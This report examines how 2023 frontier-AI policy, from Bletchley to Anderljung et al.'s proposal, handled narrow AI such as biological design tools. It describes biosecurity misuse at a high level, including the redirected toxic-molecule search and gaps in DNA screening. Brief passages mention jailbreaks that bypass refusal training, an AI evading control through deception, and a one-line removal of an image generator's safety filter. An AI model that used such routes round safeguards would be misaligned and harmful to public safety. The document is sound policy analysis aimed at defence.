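# Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities in the frontier AI policy of 2023

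## What "frontier", "general-purpose" and "narrow" AI mean

The British government used the label "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities" in autumn 2023, while preparing the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It meant specialised AI systems that could help someone cause severe harm; the government's example was AI models for bioengineering. The summit's agenda covered both these systems and "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the day, including the large language models behind ChatGPT.

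Most other policy documents had a different scope. A prominent July 2023 proposal for regulating frontier AI deliberately excluded narrow models. A US executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold for models of biological sequences, and the laws and summit texts that followed mostly dealt with general-purpose models. Whether a document covers a given system depends on a few overlapping terms that writers use in slightly different ways.

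### The basic terms

Narrow AI is AI built for a single task or a small set of tasks. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper for the summit, gives the examples of chess and sentiment analysis (judging whether the mood of a text is favourable or hostile). What a chess program has learned does not help it translate a sentence. Narrow systems can still be very strong at their own task. The UK government's examples of "powerful narrow AI" include AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and DALL·E 3, which makes images from written descriptions.

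Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They meant any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of their examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that OpenAI released in 2020. Users could get passable work from it on many tasks just by describing them in plain words, including many tasks that OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do.

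A general-purpose AI model can do a wide variety of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, for example, can translate, write computer code and summarise long documents. "Foundation model" describes how developers build and reuse a model, while "general-purpose" describes the range of things it can do. The terms usually apply to the same models, but a foundation model can support many applications in one field and be useless outside it. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) defined "highly capable narrow AI" as foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks, normally within a field such as biology. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quoted a definition that gives the image generator DALL-E as an example of a foundation model. Three months later, the British discussion paper classed its successor, DALL·E 3, as narrow. Both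 descriptions can be right, since "foundation model" refers to how a model is trained and "narrow" refers to its range of tasks.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The obvious example in 2023 was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Definitions differ in what they add to this. The British government required only that a model match or exceed the best existing ones, whereas Anderljung and colleagues also required that it could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) added a clause on "relevant specific narrow AI". Usage has since settled closer to the basic definition. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes frontier AI systems as state-of-the-art general-purpose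 models and treats biological tools as a separate class.

A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. The best-known example, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The research group Epoch AI catalogued nearly a hundred such models in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Some predict structures, some generate new protein sequences to a specification, and others predict which molecules will bind to a protein or find the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off. Many use the same architecture as language models, with amino acids or DNA letters in place of words. During training, these models fill in hidden parts of known sequences and so learn the patterns that evolution has left in them.

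A biological design tool is a biological AI model that helps to design new proteins or other biological agents. The Frontier Model Forum uses "biological tools" to cover what other writers call biological AI models, biological design tools or biological foundation models. Defining these models by their data is useful because, as Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) argue, the type of data used in training is closely tied to what a model can eventually do, including the capabilities that worry biosecurity specialists.

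Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easy to confuse with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures the speed of a computer. For language models and their biological relatives there is a common approximation, which Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, apply to protein models:

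C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is roughly a word or part of a word in a language model, and one amino acid in a protein model. A model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 needed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 35,000 times as much.

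Lawmakers use training compute because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do. A compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite two: 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, for general-purpose AI with systemic risk, and 10²⁶ FLOP in the US AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule. A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its search also covered biology, where it found none. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 foundation models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

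The frontier has moved just as fast. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI places above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. GPT-4, which defined the frontier in 2023, is far behind it in late 2026.

### Generality and hazard

How many things an AI system can do is separate from its hazard, meaning its potential to help cause severe harm such as mass casualties. Some general-purpose systems are hazardous and some are not, and the same is true of narrow systems.

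| | Low hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A chess program | A chemistry model that searches for toxic molecules |
| General-purpose | An older language model such as GPT-3 | A language model that could guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon |

The British scope for the summit followed this grid. It included frontier AI and dangerous narrow AI, and excluded low-risk narrow systems and foundation models below the frontier.

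A narrow system's capability does not indicate how hazardous it is unless one also knows what task it performs. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any human and endangers nobody. Capability and hazard are more closely linked in general-purpose models, because a model that improves across the board also improves at chemistry, biology and breaking into computers. "The most capable general-purpose models" is therefore a rough but workable proxy for "the most hazardous general-purpose models".

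A model's intended task does not always determine whether it is dangerous. The UK government's 2024 paper on regulation gave the example of a drug discovery model that someone could misuse to create harmful compounds. The knowledge needed to avoid a poisonous drug is much the same as the knowledge needed to find a poison, so a model can be hazardous even if its makers intended it only for medicine.

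Generality also comes in degrees. Epoch AI has a category of "general-purpose biological sequence models", which are general only within biology. They learn from large collections of unlabelled sequences without any particular task in view, and researchers then fine-tune them (train them a little further on specialised data) to predict a protein's structure, its function or its location in the cell. Even models built for one purpose can be adapted to others. AlphaFold 2 was built to predict protein structure, but researchers have adapted it to predict whether a single change in a human protein disrupts its function. A definition based on whether a model can do "a wide variety of tasks" needs to specify how different the tasks must be, and most of the documents do not.

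The two kinds of system can also work together. A language model can choose a biological tool for a user, prepare its inputs and explain its output. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned mainly with this combination, in which the general-purpose model reduces the expertise needed to use the specialised one. Together the two can be hazardous even if separate assessments of each would find little to worry about.

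### Two meanings of "narrow AI risk"

In the policy debates of 2023 people used "narrow AI" for two quite different worries.

One concern was everyday harm from systems already in use. A hiring tool may rank women below equally qualified men, or a facial recognition system may lead the police to the wrong person. These harms happen when a system does the job it was bought for badly or unfairly. Each case affects one person or a few, though the total over millions of decisions can be large. The usual remedies are rules about use, such as audits, anti-discrimination law and a right to appeal to a human.

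The other worry was severe harm from a specialised system, for example a model that helps someone design a more dangerous pathogen. In this case the system works well, but the user intends harm, and a single incident could kill many people. Rules about use are weak protection against someone willing to break the law, so attention shifts to what data developers train the model on, who can obtain it, and whether suppliers check orders for the materials an attacker would need.

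Both meanings appear in *AI Safety Summit*, the UK government's published introduction for participants, and a reader could come away with either. It first refers to "specific narrow AI" with potentially dangerous capabilities, where the concern is severe harm. A few paragraphs later, it discusses the risks of the technology "in use cases" and says that the government sometimes calls these narrow AI systems. The explanation that follows returns to severe harm, since it is about how narrow or general the riskiest future systems will be.

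"Narrow" is a poor word for AI that causes everyday harm, because it describes the application and not necessarily the model. A company can screen job applicants with a general-purpose language model, and the British discussion paper treats bias in recruitment, lending and healthcare as a problem of frontier models.

The summit's organisers did separate the two worries in substance. The UK government left bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation to domestic policy and existing international processes, such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe. The summit was to focus on misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The Bletchley Declaration likewise discusses AI in housing, employment and justice in its opening paragraphs, and mentions narrow AI only later, in the paragraph on the frontier. "Narrow AI with dangerous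 capabilities" therefore refers to specialised systems that could cause severe harm.

### Three systems for testing a definition

Definitions of scope are easier to compare when one asks what they do with actual systems. Three are especially useful:

- A GPT-4-class language model: general-purpose, with training compute of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- xTrimoPGLM-100B: a protein model with 100 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens, which by the formula above comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
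- A small chemistry model: a drug-discovery system that researchers redirected in an experiment of 2022 to search for toxic molecules, with over 40,000 candidates as the result.

A rule based on breadth covers only the language model. A compute threshold also covers the protein model if lawmakers set it low enough, but the chemistry model is too small for any threshold they have adopted. A rule based on dangerous capabilities could in principle cover all three, but someone would have to decide, model by model, what counts as dangerous.

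### The documents by date

- July 2023: Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules for frontier AI and left narrow models out.
- October 2023: The UK government set out the scope of its summit, with some narrow AI included.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed an executive order with a separate, lower compute threshold for biological models.
- 30 October 2023: The G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
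- 1–2 November 2023: Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration.
- February 2024: The UK government defined highly capable general-purpose AI and highly capable narrow AI side by side.
- May 2024: South Korea and the UK held the second summit, in Seoul, shortly after the interim edition of an international scientific report on AI safety came out.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act came into force, with special duties for general-purpose models.
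- January 2025: President Trump revoked the Biden order, and the first full International AI Safety Report appeared.
- February 2025: France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- September 2025: California enacted a law on frontier models, known as SB 53.
- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report came out, devoted, as *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) describes it, to the risks of general-purpose AI.
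- February 2026: India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- July 2026: The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on frontier AI agents that use biological tools.

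## The toxic-molecule experiment of 2022 and the warnings about biological tools

By autumn 2023 policymakers had one concrete demonstration, from chemistry, that a narrow system could be hazardous. For biology, where an agent that spreads from person to person could do far more damage, they had to rely mostly on the judgement of experts, who disagreed.

### The experiment

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Collaborations is a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases. It had never considered the question. Its scientists worked at computers and thought of toxicity as something to keep out of a medicine.

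The company's software proposes new molecules and normally scores them higher if they are likely to act on a disease and lower if they are likely to be poisonous. For the talk, Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, set it to look for toxic molecules instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the company's models predicted that they would be more toxic than existing agents.

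Urbina and Ekins did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether a chemist could make them, so the toxicity of the 40,000 candidates is a software prediction. The candidates also differed greatly from the compounds that the toxicity model had learned from, and predictions are least dependable for such molecules. With two co-authors, Urbina and Ekins described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 and withheld the details. King's College London, a co-author's university, went further and called the molecules "highly toxic" in its announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, more carefully describes the experiment as showing how easily someone can redirect a drug-design system and how many candidates it produces, while leaving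 open whether any of them would poison people.

Even on that reading, the result was awkward for policy, because ranking AI systems by general ability or training compute would not have identified this one as dangerous. Hundreds of other companies were using AI in the same field, often with public software and data. Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the findings. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues drew on the experiment in the same proposal that left out narrow models.

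The team suggested remedies mostly for companies and universities. Developers could offer their models through a controlled interface that lets them limit what users request, and could check users' credentials before giving them access. The team also wanted a hotline for reporting misuse and better ethics training for science students.

Some specialists thought the alarm was premature. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what looked possible in theory. Before anyone regulated the technology, she wanted evidence that it could readily help to build a weapon. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the experiment, von Csefalvay (2022) remarked that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more.

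These are good objections in the case of chemical weapons. An attacker gains little from thousands of untested alternatives to agents that already work, unless a new molecule is not on the lists governments use to control known ones. The worry is more convincing in biology, where a new design might in principle do something no existing agent does.

### Sandbrink's distinction

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Oxford, extended the argument to biology in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which he first posted in June 2023. The paper starts from the toxic-molecule experiment and distinguishes two kinds of system that people had tended to discuss together. Language models such as GPT-4 may widen access to existing knowledge, while biological design tools, a term Sandbrink introduced, may raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst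 that a skilled actor could do.

| | Language models | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | More people can do what experts already can | Experts can do what nobody could before |
| Feared user | Someone with little training | A skilled scientist, a well-equipped group or a state |
| Developers of the leading models in 2023 | A few large companies | Many universities and companies |
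| Usual access in 2023 | Often through the developer's own service | Often free to download |

A language model can pull together scattered sources, explain them at the reader's level, and bring up things the reader did not know to ask about. Sandbrink expected later models to help users when an experiment failed, and eventually to direct laboratory robots. His evidence was thin. He cited a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to identify potential pandemic pathogens and possible ways of obtaining them. No comparison group did the same task with an ordinary search engine, so the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots added. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) reported preliminary findings from the research organisation RAND that October. The language models tested could produce worrying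 text, but the researchers left for later work the question of whether it would make any difference to a real attack.

The first of the three parts of Sandbrink's case about design tools rests on the hypothesis that natural pathogens evolve under a trade-off between spreading easily and being deadly. A good enough design tool might let someone escape the trade-off and create an agent worse than anything in nature.

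States have often found biological weapons too unpredictable to use. The United States, for example, developed them in the 1960s but kept them out of its war plans, partly because they might harm its own troops. If design tools made such weapons more predictable or easier to confine to a target, states might want them more.

Third, many existing controls rely on similarity to known threats. Export lists name known organisms, and companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences. A new design might not match anything on record.

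In 2023 only the last of these was a near-term problem. Sandbrink said the tools of the time could create proteins with fairly simple, single functions, and he called the risks he listed largely speculative. He published the taxonomy so that other researchers could look for evidence.

A language model that operated a design tool for a novice would combine the two dangers. A design tool whose output worked the first time might also combine them, because its user could skip much of the laboratory testing. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* has since reported that the distinction between language models and design tools is starting to blur.

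The distinction still mattered to anyone planning a summit or a law in 2023, because rules for the most capable general-purpose models would deal with the spread of existing knowledge but miss the tools that Sandbrink expected to create new dangers. After the summit, Halstead pointed out in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the usual way of testing a model also works poorly for design tools. Testers can ask a chatbot for dangerous information that experts already have and see whether it complies. To test a design tool the same way, they might have to create a dangerous design that nobody had before, and then do risky experiments to find out whether it worked.

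### What biosecurity organisations asked for

In August 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, addressed a briefing to the government, written with a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. In the briefing, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) used the toxic-molecule experiment as an example of malicious use. They recommended impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, particularly for frontier AI and for AI applications in "sensitive domains". They also wanted the government to explore licensing, registration and liability for increasingly capable systems.

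The pairing of frontier AI with a second, more specialised category is close to the scope the government later chose for its summit, but broader. Janjeva and colleagues considered accidents as well as misuse, and their examples of safety-critical sectors include transport and energy.

On 18 October 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a report on AI and biological weapons. The report traced the development of a weapon from first intention to release and examined where specialised AI tools might help. It also sorted biological tools by what they could do, how mature they were, and which uses carried a high risk of misuse. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose described the task as monitoring, measuring and mitigating the risks, and warned that without careful assessment people could overstate the threat as easily as miss it. Detailed requests on biological tools followed only in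 March 2024. Even then, the Centre thought the risks were too poorly understood to design a regulatory framework of the right scope.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, produced the fullest set of recommendations. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 experts and held a workshop in August for *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. According to NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, the report came out in London on the margins of the summit. The British government had already settled the summit's agenda by then.

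Carter and colleagues proposed an international "AI-Bio Forum" where developers and biosecurity experts would work out safeguards together. They asked national governments to make rules much faster, including by setting up experimental bodies that would expire on a set date. They wanted developers to evaluate models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests and control who could use them, and governments to support this through funding, regulation and other incentives. They also called for research on further safeguards, stronger checks on synthetic DNA, and more money for pandemic preparedness.

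Carter and colleagues were more tentative about the narrow tools themselves. Most safeguards of the time worked only while the developer controlled the model, but university groups built many of the design tools and generally released them for anyone to download and modify. The report's writers wanted funders and publishers to reconsider releasing some tools openly. They did not settle which tools to restrict, how to verify that a user was legitimate or how much useful research the restrictions would prevent. Some of the experts they interviewed favoured government oversight of models above a certain size, but the example given was language models.

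They pressed governments hardest for a legal duty to screen DNA orders. Many suppliers already checked customers and sequences voluntarily, and several experts wanted similar customer checks at contract laboratories and other suppliers. Many also thought AI-designed proteins would soon make screening harder, because a harmful protein might keep its function while looking little like anything in the databases. Carter and colleagues therefore wanted new screening tools that would predict what a sequence does. Sandbrink also supported mandatory screening, but noted that nobody yet knew how often a redesigned toxin would still work. Screening can also stop an attacker whatever software they used, so governments can require it without first deciding which AI models are dangerous.

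### Doubts about laboratory skill and materials

A design on a computer can cause harm only if someone makes it. The experts whom Carter and colleagues interviewed said an attacker would also need money, equipment, biological materials, and practical laboratory skill. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology. According to Sandbrink, he failed at an important laboratory step even though he had the written protocols.

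How much AI could help depends on the kind of skill. Sandbrink thought a chatbot would do little for physical dexterity, such as handling a pipette. It might help more with small adjustments that people can explain but rarely publish, and with knowledge normally spread across a team of specialists.

Novices' lack of laboratory skill is a strong objection to the fear that chatbots could make them dangerous. The objection is weaker for biological design tools, because the feared user is already a trained scientist. Scientists also face obstacles, such as the quality of the designs. Experts told Carter and colleagues that 20 to 50 per cent of designs succeeded in the best cases of protein design, and users had to make and test many candidates to find the good ones. xTrimoPGLM, then a leading tool, could design proteins of up to 200 amino acids, while many natural proteins have more than 300.

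A whole pathogen is much harder to design than a protein. How easily it spreads and how ill it makes people depend on many genes acting together, and on the immunity and behavior of the people exposed. Scientists had the genome of the COVID-19 virus early in the pandemic but could not predict from it how the virus would spread. Some of the experts therefore considered entirely new agents unlikely, and expected simpler changes to known proteins and pathogens to be more reliable, at least in the near term.

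These doubts have persisted. Virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* in 2025 questioned why AI should be better than nature at making pathogens more dangerous, and the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* still treats the move from design to physical testing as a bottleneck. But Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb.

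In 2023 there was not enough data to settle the matter. Participants in a meeting held by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) in late November, after the summit, still found it unclear how far foundation models would lower the barriers to biological weapons. There was even less evidence about biological tools. Halstead, writing after the EU had passed its AI Act, knew of no published assessment of their risks. Meanwhile the tools were multiplying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 of them across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

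## The July 2023 proposal that left narrow models out

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, did much to spread the term "frontier AI". Its 24 authors, who did not all agree with everything in it, came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, several universities and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, where Anderljung worked. In *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023), the law firm Bristows traced much of the British summit's focus to this paper. It also noted that the paper's definition leaves out narrow models, while the summit's scope included them.

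### The definition and the three problems

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They give four examples of such capabilities: letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing personalised disinformation with little human effort, enabling catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

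They wrote "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a new model had capabilities this dangerous. They did not think that any model in use in mid-2023 had them, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

Anderljung and colleagues saw three problems that set frontier models apart from most other software. One is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but a particular skill can improve abruptly, as researchers have seen with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers think these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing success often matters most in practice. Nobody can test a model on every possible task, and users find new abilities after release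 by fine-tuning the model, wording requests better or connecting it to other software.

Deployment safety is another problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users have found "jailbreaks", phrasings that get around this training. Developers also often cannot see the context that makes an output harmful, since the same persuasive text can be used in an office memo or a propaganda campaign.

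The last is proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse a model than can build it. Models spread through open release, imitation and theft. Meta gave its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, but users posted it on several websites within a week of its announcement.

The paper proposed three groups of remedies. Safety standards would have developers test models for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide how to release a model, and monitor it afterwards. Disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection would help regulators see what companies were building. Measures to secure compliance could begin with voluntary certification and progress to fines or licences. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing too heavy a burden for the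 models of 2023, but possibly right for later ones. One precedent they cited was the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

### The case for leaving narrow models out

The definition of frontier AI in "Frontier AI Regulation" covers only foundation models, so it excludes narrow models, even those with capabilities dangerous enough to qualify otherwise. The paper's examples are models that optimise for the toxicity of compounds, as in the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, or for the virulence of pathogens.

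They give their reasons in one sentence and a footnote. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. If a developer makes a model that optimises for toxicity or virulence, the harm is intended, or at least foreseeable.
2. Rules aimed at that particular harm therefore suit the model better than rules designed for unexpected dangers.
3. Various laws should already cover anyone who creates a dangerous narrow model on purpose, and the developer's state of mind makes it easier to establish liability.
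4. Where existing law does not clearly apply, changing it would be appropriate and urgent.

Footnote 11 limits the exclusion. A foundation model still counts as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in one narrow field. The rules would therefore cover a large language model with extra training in virology. They would probably also cover a language model that operates a biological tool, since Anderljung and colleagues count the use of external tools among the ways a model gains capabilities after release.

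It is less clear whether the footnote brings a large protein model back into the proposal's scope. A foundation model has to learn from broad data, and the paper's appendix treats general web text as broad and weather data as narrow. Protein sequences seem closer to weather data. A developer could reply that a protein model also adapts to many tasks, but those tasks are all within biology.

Leaving narrow models out of the July proposal did not imply that they were safe. Four months earlier, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) had argued in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that some misuses justify limits on who can use a model, and one of their three case studies was AI that predicts new toxins. The July paper left such systems to other rules. Its argument for doing so depends on whether the harm is foreseeable and whether those other rules existed.

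### A protein model built for medicine

A model built to make pathogens more virulent is an easy case, but hardly any biological AI models have that purpose. Developers build protein models to understand disease or design medicines.

Harm from these models is foreseeable in a loose sense, because after the 2022 experiment any developer in the field could know that someone might misuse a medical model. But a regulator or a court has to know which models are dangerous and what they make possible, and in 2023 nobody had a good answer to either question. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that there was no agreed definition of a design tool "of concern". US policy on biological research did list experiments of concern, such as those that change which hosts a pathogen can infect, but that list was also contested and under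 revision.

The point about the developer's state of mind also works badly here. It helps in prosecuting someone who deliberately builds a model to find poisons. But a university group that publishes a protein model to speed up vaccine research has no such intent, and has done the right thing by the norms of its field. The person who means harm is a later user, who may not have trained anything. Misuse of a frontier model likewise involves a well-meaning developer and a malicious customer. The argument from foreseeable harm is therefore sound for models built to do damage but weak for dual-use models, which can serve good or bad ends and were the main concern of biosecurity specialists.

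### The three problems in biology

If the three problems justify special rules for frontier models, they may also justify rules for a biological model that anyone can download, to the extent that it raises the same problems.

Unexpected capabilities are less of a problem with narrow models. A protein model will not suddenly learn to write malicious code, so testers know roughly where to look. Surprises can still occur within biology, as when researchers adapted AlphaFold 2 to judge the effects of mutations. The performance of narrow models is also harder to forecast. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data or computing power, as scarce even for language models that specialise in biology.

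Deployment safety is at least as serious a problem for narrow models as for chatbots. Once people have their own copy of a model, they can remove its safeguards. Moulange and colleagues mention that deleting a single line of code disabled the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The alternative is to offer the model through an online service that its developers control, which small academic groups may be unable to afford. Filters, like DNA screening, also struggle with entirely new designs.

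Proliferation applies most clearly, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves use AlphaFold 2 as an example of it. DeepMind announced the model in November 2020, and two years later outside researchers released OpenFold, which was about as capable and needed much less training data. Such models are also cheap to copy. Moulange and colleagues calculated that RoseTTAFold, another open model for predicting protein structures, took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which meant four weeks on eight chips at a cost of about $10,000. GPT-4 took more than 50,000 times as much computation.

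So two of the three problems apply to openly released biological models, and the third applies in part, but the same rules would not necessarily work for them. The frontier proposal relies on developers being few and well funded. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to strengthen society's defences. Biological tools were already much closer to being affordable to build on that scale.

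Moulange and colleagues, two of whom worked at GovAI, focused their reply on this. They expected rules designed for foundation models to work poorly for biological design tools, because a regulator would struggle to track so many scattered developers. Developers could work from countries with looser rules, and those who stayed might be unable to afford compliance.

They proposed 25 other possible measures and thought seven especially promising. Four of the seven resembled what Carter and colleagues had asked for: tests for dangerous capabilities, controlled access to models, identity checks on users and screening of DNA orders. The other three were channels for reporting vulnerabilities, security for laboratory equipment, and publicly funded infrastructure for sharing models safely. Anderljung and colleagues also supported DNA screening, as a complement to their own proposal.

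Rules written for a handful of large companies do not suit hundreds of small laboratories, whether or not those laboratories can foresee the harm. This is a better reason for the exclusion than foreseeability, but it is a reason to write different rules for narrow models. If nobody writes them, the risks from those models remain unaddressed.

### The laws that were supposed to apply

*Frontier AI Regulation* says in a footnote that various laws should already cover the deliberate creation of dangerous narrow models, but does not name any. Most of the law on biological and chemical weapons deals with physical materials. The Select Agent Program, for example, covers people who hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anderljung and Hazell had pointed out in March that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals and their ingredients, and do little to control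 information about how toxic a substance is or how to make it.

Some US export controls apply to software and information, but according to Moulange and colleagues, the Commerce Department's rules exempted most software that was publicly available online. The State Department's rules had no equivalent exemption, and no agency had explained how either set of rules applied to biological design tools. A laboratory might therefore avoid the Commerce Department's rules by publishing its model, which is also the hardest form of release to reverse.

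Other kinds of law had similar gaps. Reviews of dual-use research covered laboratory experiments, and Moulange and colleagues suggested extending them to experiments that produce risky training data, such as measurements of how easily a virus spreads. Nearly all open-source licences disclaim liability for misuse. Lawmakers could override those disclaimers, but it was unclear whether the European Commission's proposed AI liability directive would cover open-source software. The US Congress was considering a bill on AI and biosecurity, but it was about assessing the risk.

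Anyone who used a model to make a weapon would be breaking the law. The gap came earlier, when a well-meaning developer trained and released the model. To close it, the proposal relied on its last step, which urged lawmakers to amend the law urgently but did not draft what they should enact.

### Writing the definition into law

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. In an appendix, they say that a legal definition should cover a model only if there is good reason to think it could be dangerous, and that developers should be able to work out before training whether a planned model falls under it.

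These two aims are in tension, because nobody can reliably predict a model's dangerous capabilities before the model exists. An expert regulator could keep a list of the capabilities that count, but the list might grow over the years until it burdened harmless work. Breadth is also vague, so instead of defining it, a regulator could list types of model, or behaviours such as competently answering questions on many subjects.

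The simplest option in the appendix is a compute threshold, with 10²⁶ FLOP as the example. Reaching it would have cost roughly $100 million or more in 2023, so any developer it covered could afford to comply. As methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula. They also worried that someone could further train an open model from just below the threshold, and suggested light rules on releasing models somewhat below it. They found none of their options fully satisfying.

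The proposal also called for a clear exemption for models below the threshold, to protect small and academic developers, on the assumption that their models would add very little to the overall risk. That assumption is plausible for language models but poor in biology, where universities build many of the most advanced tools and a small training budget is weak evidence of low hazard.

Anderljung and colleagues disagreed about whether danger should be part of the definition. Some preferred to define frontier development as work aimed at new and broad capabilities, which a regulator could identify without first judging how dangerous a model was. This makes the exclusion of narrow models easier to defend, because they fall outside a category based on breadth and novelty, whereas leaving a dangerous model out of a category based on danger looks like a gap. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett,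 Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) later used a definition of this kind, describing frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, with no condition about danger.

### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

Two other definitions appeared in the same month. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments with the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Commitments that concerned particular models applied only to generative models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named that frontier as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2.

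The companies promised to test such models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, including ways a model might make weapons easier to develop. A model's overall power determined whether it would be tested for these risks. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien interpreted the commitments as aimed at general-purpose models. The mention of DALL-E 2 complicates that reading a little, since it sets a separate benchmark for one specialised kind of output, though the commitments set none for biology.

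Tim Fist, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, noticed the omission at once. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he wrote that the commitments did not seem to cover narrower systems and that regulating those would also be important. He thought voluntary pledges for narrow systems would be nearly impossible to arrange, because far more people can build them than can build frontier systems.

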